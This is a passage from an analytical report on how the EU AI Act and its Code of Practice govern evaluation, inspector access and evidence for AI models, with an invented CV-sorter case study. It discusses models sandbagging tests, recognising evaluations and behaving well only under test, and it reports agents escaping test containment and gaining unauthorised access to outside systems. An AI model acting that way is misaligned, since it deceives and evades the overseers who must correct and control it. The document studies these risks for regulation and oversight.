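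Appendix 3 of the chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is right for the test itself), external validity (the result indicates how the model behaves elsewhere) and reproducibility (other people can obtain the result again). The glossary suggests ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, and keeping test questions out of the training data. These suggestions address several weaknesses that Prandi et al. and Emmerson et al. found in public benchmarks.

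### Elicitation

The rules on elicitation go further than anything in Articles 9 to 15. The provider must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that testers fail to draw out what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly. The testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. If a criminal group could retrain the model or connect it to hacking software, a test in which someone types a single question into a chat window is inadequate.

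The number of attempts alone can change a result considerably. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

The two figures describe the same model, but the 67% matters to an attacker who can check whether an attempt worked, while the 20% matters to a company that wants an assistant to be right the first time. A report that gives only one of them, without stating the number of attempts, is hard to interpret.

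The tests also have to measure how well the safeguards work when someone tries to defeat them. A model that normally refuses every request for help with a weapon might comply after a few hours of retraining. The Code therefore expects testers to have access, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. The provider then has to compare the risk from the model when its capabilities are fully elicited with the risk once the safeguards are in place.

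### External evaluators and the Model Report

A signatory must have external evaluators test the model in addition to running its own evaluations. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned and be independent of the provider financially, operationally and in management. They should also have enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

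A provider may go without an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when it has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model on the risk in question. The provider shows this by comparing the two models on short benchmarks and checking for other relevant differences.

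This second exception could be generous, because a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the provider knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference model's risks were poorly assessed, the new model might be exempt from the outside test that would have exposed the problem.

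The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. This resembles an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions. The provider must also describe how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities, and attach any available reports from external evaluators. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or one of two other exceptions applies.

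The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let an official check whether a "failure" was actually a refusal or a software fault, but five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour reliably. If the model does something worrying in 2% of test runs, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including a case. The Office would need 149 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples, and should do so whenever a risk depends on rare behaviour.

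Outsiders will see less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

### Interpretability and scalable oversight in the Code

The chapter does not name interpretability or scalable oversight, but it treats a lack of "model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk. Its evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to a model's activations, so an evaluation could include a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The provider must use state-of-the-art techniques against deception, so it may have to use these methods once they work better than the alternatives.

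For now, the Code focuses more on a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. It lists methods for making this reasoning transparent among emerging safeguards, and gives a loss of legibility as an example of a change that the AI Office should know about. Reading the reasoning takes less work than studying activations, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The Code partly addresses this by recommending reasoning traces as evidence only if they are representative of the model's "inner workings". A provider would probably need interpretability methods to check whether they are.

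The Code treats oversight mainly as something that could fail. It lists the ability to evade human oversight as a dangerous capability, and the level of oversight as a factor that affects risk. It has no equivalent of Article 14, which provides for a trained person who can override each output. An engineer at a model developer cannot approve millions of conversations a day, so the developer relies on automated monitoring, which the Code lists as an example of a safeguard.

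The Model Report must describe how the provider uses the model, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This requirement is directly relevant to scalable oversight, because the AI Office should learn from the report if a company uses one model to grade its successor's safety tests. The Office could then ask whether the two models make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues' results on AI judges suggest they might.

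### What a developer reports

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how the three kinds of tool can appear in one document. The card is public, so it may contain less than the confidential Model Report.

The evaluations covered hacking and weapons, among other subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practices with the Code. It reports that Anthropic gave the model flexible limits on how much text it could generate in the cyber tests, and that in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Anthropic reported results over five attempts. Both choices make the tests less likely to have underestimated the model's capabilities.

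The automated auditor served as scalable oversight, producing more test conversations than people could have produced alone. The model's remarks in about 13% of these conversations raised the suspicion that it behaved well because it recognised the tests, so Anthropic used interpretability to check whether this was true.

The three tools support different parts of the argument. The auditor gave Anthropic more conversations in which to notice the problem, but Anthropic needed the internal check to show that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour. An official who read five random conversations would have had only about an even chance of seeing one of the remarks.

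Readers of the card also rely heavily on Anthropic's candour, because the company ran the tests, chose the patterns to suppress and wrote the account. An outsider can't work out from the card alone how the model behaves when it doesn't treat its situation as a possible test.

### The legal standing of the Code

Providers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an "adequate voluntary tool" for this, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that choose another method.

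However, Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter's objectives that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament's research service points out that it gives no presumption of conformity. A signatory therefore has none to rely on if the AI Office challenges an evaluation. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

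In August 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A further company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 are smaller companies whose models may not have systemic risk, in which case that chapter does not apply to them. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail. This gives companies a reason to sign, though a company with good evaluations of its own might prefer to defend them directly.

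### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only persuade providers. It received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discussed a company's risk assessments and suggested improvements. The European Commission said these talks would continue, and perhaps intensify, after the Office gained formal powers on 2 August 2026.

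The Office used those powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright.

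According to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*, a panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to systemic risks, and the Office's lead scientific adviser on testing and evaluation is Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. A formal alert from the panel can lead the Office to evaluate a model itself. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

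Two incidents in the summer tested these arrangements. OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers had to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

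Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of Euronews' reporting in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to disclose every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices in response. The formal steps made public by the end of November were requests for information, not fines or recalls.

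It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raises. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts laboratory tests outside the Commission's authority. The argument is stronger for a model that no customer has used than for one already on sale. Article 55 also counts against it, because it refers to systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. Both companies have signed the Code, which also covers the period before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the law.

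The incidents also show a tension in the evaluation rules. Testers should give a model good tools and remove its safeguards to find out what it can do, but this can make the tested version more dangerous than the one customers use. More realistic evaluations therefore need stronger containment. The Code calls for signatories to isolate models in secure environments, and an assessor should treat the evidence for that isolation as seriously as the test score.

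### A better home for these tools?

Tests for dangerous capabilities fit this regime much better than conformity assessment. The maker of a CV sorter has little reason to find out whether its language model could design a virus, and might lack the expertise and access to do so. The model's developer can test this once for everyone. The Code also explicitly covers elicitation, deception and models' ability to recognize tests, whereas a provider of a high-risk system has to address these under general requirements on risk and robustness.

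On paper, signatories of the Code also face more outside scrutiny than providers that use internal control. Unlike those providers, they normally need an external evaluator for each systemic risk and have to send their reasoning to a regulator without being asked.

The main objection to this regime is that it relies on what providers choose to find and report. A developer sets its own risk tiers, designs most of the tests, selects the evaluators and decides whether to release the model. A company under pressure from competitors might set a tier's threshold just above its model's latest score or pick an evaluator known to be lenient. Internal control has the same weakness, but a mistake about a frontier model could affect far more people than a mistake about one hiring tool.

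The dispute over the summer incidents offers some support for both sides. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, which suggests that it does not simply accept what providers send. But the incidents were already public. A poor evaluation that has not yet led to an incident is harder to notice, and the Office needs people with the time and skill to look for such evaluations.

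Staffing is therefore a serious constraint. Christoph described the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified evaluators as even smaller. He cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who led the Code's drafting had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission still faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resources of enforcement.

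The Office is trying to make external evaluations more trustworthy. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's.

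A scoring system would make it harder to hire an evaluator who is unqualified or not independent, but it would not show whether a particular result is right. The Office could check results by having someone else repeat a few evaluations from each Model Report. If a provider reports that its model completes 14% of simulated attacks and an independent team with the same tools gets 30%, the Office has good reason to doubt the other numbers in the report.

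## Who may inspect the model, and how deeply?

The AI Act gives outside inspectors very different levels of access to a model. When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it can demand the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and change the model's internal state while it runs. A notified body assessing a high-risk system may see the trained model only as a last resort. The maker of a CV sorter checks its own conformity, a procedure called internal control, so it doesn't have to show its model to any outsider before sale.

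### What each level of access makes possible

An inspector who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can run benchmarks, try hidden instructions and swap the first names on CVs. This access is also enough for SHAP and counterfactual explanations, which require many queries. Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs require the model's activations, so the inspector must either run the model from its weights or have the provider's engineers run it.

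| Access | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries through the provider's interface | Measure accuracy, bias and resistance to attack; calculate SHAP values |
| Training and test data | Check whether groups of people are missing; find test questions that the model saw in training |
| A version without safeguards, or permission to retrain | Find out what the model could do for a determined attacker |
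| Weights and activations | Train probes; suppress patterns linked to recognising tests, then repeat the tests |
| Hosting infrastructure | Confirm that the tested version is the one customers use |
| Records and staff | Learn which tests the provider ran and why it dropped some of them |

Anthropic's 2025 search for a planted goal allows a rough comparison of access levels. Of the four teams, only the one limited to conversing with the model failed. This fits the view that queries are not enough, but the evidence is weak. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team limited to conversation.

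The exercise also doesn't show whether it was the internals or the training data that helped the other teams. The difference matters under the Act because a notified body can get the data much more easily than the model. The AuditBench results also suggest that deeper access doesn't guarantee better results.

### The legal powers compared

| Inspector | What it inspects | Data, documents and tests | Inside the model |
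|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body (Annex VII) | Certain high-risk systems, before sale and in later audits | Technical documentation; full access to data sets where its task requires it; further tests | The trained model and its relevant parameters, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | High-risk systems on the market | Documentation and data sets, as far as its task requires | Source code, if needed to assess conformity and if checks based on documents and data are exhausted or insufficient |
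| AI Office, for systems under its supervision (Articles 75 and 75a) | Mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | The same, plus orders to explain the system and preserve data | Source code on the same conditions; it may also order access to the "AI system" |
| Commission (Article 92) | General-purpose models | Its own evaluation, or one by experts it appoints | Weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and the model's state while running |

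The last-resort condition for notified bodies protects companies from unnecessary searches, but it works badly when a system passes every behavioural test because it recognises the tests. An inspector most needs to see the model's internals in that case, yet the provider can point to the perfect results and argue that the other means of checking were sufficient.

The notified body would need a reason to distrust those results. It might find remarks in the model's written reasoning that a CV looks artificial, or see much worse results on real applications than on test ones. It could then argue that more tests of the same kind would not resolve its doubts and that it needs access to the model's parameters. Without such evidence, the body would find the request hard to justify, even if the model had recognised every test as a test.

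The difficulty for market surveillance authorities is that "source code" may not include a model's weights. A neural network's code mostly specifies how to multiply and add numbers, while nearly everything the model has learned is in the weights. If the term excludes weights, an authority could read the CV sorter's code and still be unable to train a probe.

The Act's wording gives some support to this narrow reading of Article 74, because Annex VII expressly mentions trained models and parameters and Article 74 does not. But it would be strange if the public authority that polices the market had less access than the private certifier whose work it may have to question. The Commission's detailed rules on access, which mention weights, cover only general-purpose models, so they do not settle the question for Article 74.

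Under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, authorities can also acquire a product under a cover identity, inspect it and reverse-engineer it, which may be more useful in practice. An official posing as an employer could buy the CV sorter and submit pairs of applications over several weeks, mixed with ordinary ones. The provider would not know which customer was the inspector, so it could not give that customer special treatment.

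Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, have to go through the market surveillance authority. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain the documentation they need for their work from the authority, which must request any missing documents from the provider or deployer. If the documents are not enough to show whether the CV sorter has broken discrimination law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

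### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. It may then evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the provider's compliance if earlier requests did not produce enough information. The request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

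Article 92 itself mentions only access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what this can involve:

- ordinary access through a programming interface
- internal access, which may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider"
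- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction

The last item would let the Commission's experts repeat the kind of check Anthropic made on Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of relying on the company's account of it.

Employee-level access may matter just as much. A developer's staff can often use versions of a model that customers never see, including some without safety training, and internal tools for running thousands of tests at once. The Commission can ask for any such version that staff have. The list is not exhaustive, so the Commission could also ask for something no employee has yet, such as a new tool for recording activations.

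The Commission's access must suit the evaluation's objectives, and the decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. For example, an evaluation of whether a model gives useful advice on hacking would not obviously justify a demand for every document about the model's training data.

The decision can also set minimum query rates, which matter because a provider could make a thorough evaluation impractical by limiting the rate. At ten queries a minute, the Commission would need 45 hours to run 27,000 trials, and more than five weeks to run each trial 20 times to measure random variation. The regulation requires providers to avoid technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation.

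The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If a provider could read secret test prompts in its logs, it could train its next model to pass those tests, and the Commission would have to write new ones.

But logs also protect the provider. If someone copied the weights during an evaluation, the access log might be the only way to find out who did it. The limit to what is "necessary" allows a compromise in which the provider stops recording prompts and answers but still records every file that leaves its servers.

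If the findings point to a breach, the provider can contest them before the Commission imposes a fine, and has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file under strict confidentiality terms, except for the Commission's internal documents. In urgent cases that threaten serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence, even before it opens formal proceedings.

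By the end of November 2026, there was no public example of an evaluation with this kind of access.

### The independent experts

The Commission can have outside experts carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list it keeps, through a public tender, or by directly appointing members of the scientific panel.

When judging an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts file a declaration of interests, and must remain independent throughout the appointment and protect confidential information. Before appointing them, the Commission checks that they have, or can use, suitable information security procedures.

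The Commission has to take contracts within the 12-month look-back period into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an evaluator. A strict ban might leave it with very few people to choose from, because the Code of Practice normally requires developers to hire external evaluators, and those evaluators are the people with the skills the Commission needs. An organisation that tested one company's model in March would have a contract within the period if the Commission approached it in October, even to evaluate a competitor's model.

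A year is also rather short for some conflicts of interest, because an expert whose last contract ended 13 months ago may be hoping for another. The words "at least" allow the Commission to look further back, which would be sensible for anyone who has earned a large part of their income from one developer.

A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may remove the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This high threshold makes it difficult for a provider to delay an evaluation by objecting to the expert. The provision cites the wrong paragraph for these objections, apparently because of a drafting mistake.

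### When the AI Office also supervises the system

The Act originally gave the AI Office a role in supervising systems that a provider built on its own general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments made this role exclusive and extended it to cases where different companies in the same group develop the model and the system. They also made the Office responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

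If a model developer sells its own CV sorter, the AI Office supervises both the sorter and the model. If an unrelated firm builds the sorter on the same model, a national authority supervises the sorter. National authorities also supervise systems built on a provider's own model if those systems relate to products covered by Annex I, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. The same applies to certain systems provided by financial institutions, police or border authorities.

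The Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. It can appoint outside experts and auditors and order a company to preserve data. To enforce its decisions, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that could mean €500,000 a day.

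The Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. The amendments do not specify whether this includes the weights. They do not repeat the last-resort condition that applies to source code, but the recitals say the Office should not use a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one. A company could therefore argue that the Office must meet the conditions for source code before it inspects the system more deeply.

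Article 92 may provide another legal basis for inspection. It allows the Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to assess the provider's compliance with "obligations under this Regulation". If the same company provides the model and the CV sorter, those words could also cover its duties for the sorter. The better reading is probably narrower, because the article is in the part of the Act on supervising providers of general-purpose models. But the Office could still evaluate the model in its own right and use what it learned about test recognition to judge how far to trust the sorter's results.

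The amendments also make the Office responsible for third-party conformity assessments of the systems it supervises. Few of these systems will need one. A developer's CV sorter, for example, uses internal control, so the Office would normally examine it only after sale. The main candidates are biometric systems, such as an emotion recognition tool that a company builds on its own model without following a full set of harmonised standards.

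Even then, a notified body would usually test the system on the Commission's behalf. The amendments do not give that body the Commission's powers under Article 92, so it would still have to treat access to the trained model as a last resort.

The arrangement could nevertheless lead to more thorough testing. A provider normally chooses its own notified body and may prefer an undemanding one, but here the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a body. If the body does the work inadequately, the Commission can withdraw the assignment immediately. It could, for example, judge the testing inadequate if the body accepted suspiciously perfect results without further checks.

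### Are there enough qualified inspectors?

An organisation becomes a notified body only after a national authority has checked and designated it. *Notification*, by Germany's network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that "notification" is the official message telling the Commission and the other member states about the designation. Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission must keep a public list of these bodies, where readers can check the exact number.

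The number of notified bodies designated under the Act was probably zero or close to it in late 2026. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation could begin only after further implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. It complained that almost two years had passed largely unused. If designation starts in February 2027, about ten months will remain before the rules apply to biometric systems. In that time, a body has to obtain its designation, and providers have to prepare their files and pass the assessment.

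Unlike medical devices, biometric systems have no existing group of certifiers that can assess them in the meantime.

The delay began with the national authorities that enforce the Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for designating them. The European Commission also cited late designation of conformity assessment bodies in its proposal for the 2026 amendments. It has planned guidelines on the competences these bodies need and how to designate them.

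Article 31 already requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars the body and its staff from helping to develop the systems it assesses or advising on them. The body must always have enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, data and computing, and the Act's requirements. If it lacks a specialist, it can subcontract part of the work with the provider's agreement, but it remains responsible for the result.

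The official codes for a body's areas of expertise describe products and technologies, not methods of investigation, so they do not show whether its staff can train a probe. A provider submitting interpretability evidence should therefore ask early who will review it.

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) examined how these bodies prove their competence. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks organisations that test and certify. For assessments under Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, a general standard for organisations that certify products, services and processes. Jacobs and colleagues consider it suitable because these certifiers must be able to assess both the technical system and the company behind it.

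They were more worried about the assessment procedures for products under Annex I. Some product laws let a manufacturer use a procedure that examines the product but not the manufacturer's quality management system. That may be enough for a valve, but an AI system can behave unpredictably or get worse in use, so an assessor also needs to know how the company detects and handles such problems. The Commission's proposed amendment would have required a check of the quality management system but dropped the guaranteed examination of the AI system. The final text requires both, along with continuing surveillance.

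Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices do not need outside assessment, so AI safety components in them are not classified as high-risk, even when a mistake could be fatal. Where a product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so for a product with high-risk AI if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The product could then reach customers without any outsider having examined the model.

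### Secrets, costs and security

One argument against deeper access is that it could expose trade secrets. A company may have spent years finding out which data and training methods work, and an inspector who learns them may also assess its competitors. Annex VII makes access to the trained model subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets, and Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to protect confidential information. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but an inspector might still remember one company's methods while assessing another.

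Stolen weights would do more damage than an idea an inspector remembers. A thief could run the model without its safeguards or retrain it for cyberattacks. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and a small notified body is unlikely to have the security of a large AI company.

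The CV sorter's test data may contain thousands of real people's applications. If the provider used sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias under the new Article 4a, "other parties" must not access that data. But Annex VII gives a notified body full access to the testing data where its work requires this. The two rules are hard to reconcile if an assessor wants to repeat the bias test for each ethnic group. The provider might have to run the assessor's program itself and return only the totals.

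Cost is a stronger objection for small providers than for large ones. Two specialists inspecting a model for four weeks at €1,200 a day each would cost €48,000. A leading developer would hardly notice, but a firm with ten customers each paying €10,000 a year would spend almost half its annual revenue. The inspection might also provide little assurance, since researchers rarely know how many problems their methods miss on a real product.

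Those are good reasons not to examine the internals of every CV sorter, but weaker reasons to deny access once there is evidence that a system recognises tests or that its provider has left out bad results. More queries may then produce more of the same misleading answers, and the people the system misjudges are harmed if no one looks further.

Inspectors can also study a model on the provider's computers. They bring their own analysis program, run it under joint supervision, and leave with only the results. This protects the weights and reduces the need for expensive secure facilities. It is less suitable for open-ended research, because an expert who notices something strange may need to run many unplanned experiments.

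The provider would still control the computers, so it could substitute a different model. To prevent this, the inspector can ask for a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number. The inspector recalculates the hash from the weights before the analysis and records it in the file. After sale, a market surveillance authority can have the hash recalculated for the system that customers use. If the two hashes differ, the provider has changed the model since the inspection and has to explain why the old results still apply.

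## How would the evidence fit together for a system built on another company's model?

A firm that builds a high-risk system on another company's model has to produce most of the evidence for its conformity assessment itself. The model's provider must supply some facts about the model, but those facts do not show how the finished product affects people.

The example in this section is invented, including all names and test results. Fernley, a Dublin firm with 14 employees, sells a tool that ranks applicants for office jobs in Ireland. The tool sends each CV, with the job description and Fernley's instructions, to a general-purpose model that a large AI company, Orrery, runs on its own servers. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 and quotes up to three passages from the CV as its reasons. The tool recommends an interview for everyone who scores 60 or more, and a recruiter makes the decision.

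Fernley is the provider of the tool, Orrery is the provider of the model, and the employers who buy the tool are deployers. The tool is almost certainly high-risk. In the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, five experts disagreed about a medical imaging program but all judged a program that ranks CVs to be high-risk. Fernley will use internal control, so no outsider has to check its evidence before the tool is sold.

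### What Orrery must tell Fernley

Article 53(1)(b) (as published by Better Regulation) requires Orrery to give firms like Fernley enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own duties. Orrery may still protect its trade secrets. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum information required, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, number of parameters, maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data.

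Fernley can learn from this whether a long CV will fit into one request and whether Orrery allows its model to be used in recruitment, but not how well the model judges office workers. Orrery must record the results of its evaluations in a fuller file, which it only has to show to the AI Office and national authorities. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by Italian researchers and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, points out that this file also explains the training process and the main design choices. The documentation form in the Code of Practice largely divides the information in the same way.

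Article 25(4) could fill part of the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added AI models to the supplies the article covers and made breaches of it punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

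The duty starts in December 2027 for systems like Fernley's, and the Act does not list what the agreement must contain. The AI Office may recommend voluntary terms but had not yet published any when *On the Challenges* appeared in November 2026. A firm with 14 employees has little power to negotiate with Orrery, so it should ask for the few things it needs most:

- a fixed version of the model, with six months' notice before Orrery withdraws it
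- a list of known failures that could affect the scoring of documents
- a promise not to train on Fernley's test applications
- a request limit high enough to run the tests

Article 25(2) is more specific, but it applies to AI systems. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

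Fernley might argue that Orrery's interface, with its filters and built-in instructions, is already a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the line between a model and a system is unclear, so Fernley would be unwise to depend on winning that argument.

Even with a good contract, Fernley has no access to the model's weights or activations, so its evidence has to come from sending inputs to the model and studying the outputs.

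### Why a good result for the model is not enough

Suppose Orrery reports that its model refused 99.5% of requests for help with weapons and did better than its competitors on a public bias benchmark. The weapons test covers requests that Fernley's tool never sends. The bias benchmark is closer to Fernley's use, but it does not use Fernley's instructions, Irish CVs or a cutoff of 60.

The tool also includes more than the model. *On the Challenges* describes five stages in AI-assisted recruitment: extracting information from documents, turning it into a form that a computer can compare, scoring, drawing up a shortlist, and the recruiter's decision. Errors can enter at any stage. If a CV has two columns, for example, the extraction software may read straight across the page and attach the dates of one job to the title of another. The applicant may then get the wrong score even if the model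 scores the extracted information reasonably.

If each of the four automated stages handles 97% of applications correctly and their errors are independent, 88.5% of applications (0.97^4) get through all four without an error. No test of the model can show whether a recruiter will notice the errors in the other 11.5%.

Fernley can still use Orrery's results to decide what to test. If Orrery reports that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents, Fernley should test it on CVs that contain them. If the model is known to overlook details in long documents, Fernley should include some ten-page CVs in the test set.

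### What an assurance case is

Engineers developed the assurance case to connect scattered evidence like this to a conclusion. Its older form is the safety case, which *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) describes as a documented body of evidence that provides "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is adequately safe for a given application in a given environment. An assurance case can make the same kind of argument about other properties, such as fairness.

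The structure owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) separated a claim from the data behind it and from the "warrant", the reason the data support the claim. Fernley's data might be a test in which its tool found 816 of 900 suitable applicants. To claim that the tool will find most suitable applicants at a customer's firm, Fernley also needs a warrant, which a table of scores usually omits. Here the warrant is that the test applications resemble the ones the customer receives.

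*The Goal Structuring Notation* (Kelly and Weaver, 2004) describes a way to draw such arguments as diagrams. A diagram divides a top claim into smaller claims until each one is supported directly by evidence. Separate symbols mark the context, the assumptions and the reasons for each division.

The AI Act does not require an assurance case. A provider can arrange the contents of Annex IV as it likes, and a checklist may be easier for a small firm. The toolkit in *On the Challenges* breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, such as which features of a CV the provider assumes will predict job performance. The toolkit would help Fernley find missing evidence, but Fernley could answer all 488 questions without explaining why the answers together justify selling its tool.

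### Fernley's argument

Fernley's top claim is that version 1 of its tool, running on version 1 of Orrery's model, is accurate, fair, interpretable and well enough overseen to rank English-language applications for office jobs in Ireland. Fernley divides this claim into four sub-claims and sets the limits before testing. The complete file would need further claims about data, logging and cybersecurity.

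| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the tool misses at most 15% of suitable applicants | Test on 3,000 applications | The applications resemble those that customers receive; the recruiters who judged them were right |
| Bias: the same limit holds for each sex and each age group, and changing a first name alters at most 1% of recommendations | Results by group; 1,500 pairs of CVs | The groups and names cover the main risks |
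| Interpretation: the passages that the tool quotes really affect the score | Removal of quoted passages from 500 CVs | Recruiters understand what the passages mean |
| Oversight: recruiters correct at least 60% of wrong recommendations | Trial with 24 recruiters | Employers give their staff the same time and instructions |

For accuracy and bias, Fernley applies its limits to the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, not to the rate it observes. It chose a limit of 15% because recruiters screening similar applications without the tool missed 18% of the suitable ones.

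The first version failed because it missed 12 of 60 suitable applicants aged 50 or over (20%), compared with 48 of 540 younger ones (9%). The engineers removed one part of the CVs at a time and found that graduation years were lowering older applicants' scores. They changed the tool to delete those years before passing a CV to the model, and collected 3,000 new applications, with more from older people. Two recruiters read each application without seeing the score, and a third settled their disagreements. The recruiters judged 900 applicants suitable.

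| Group | Suitable applicants | Missed by the tool | Share missed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 84 | 9.3% | 11% |
| Men | 450 | 39 | 8.7% | 11% |
| Women | 450 | 45 | 10.0% | 13% |
| Under 50 | 600 | 54 | 9.0% | 11% |
| 50 or over | 300 | 30 | 10.0% | 13% |
| Women aged 50 or over | 150 | 21 | 14.0% | 20% |

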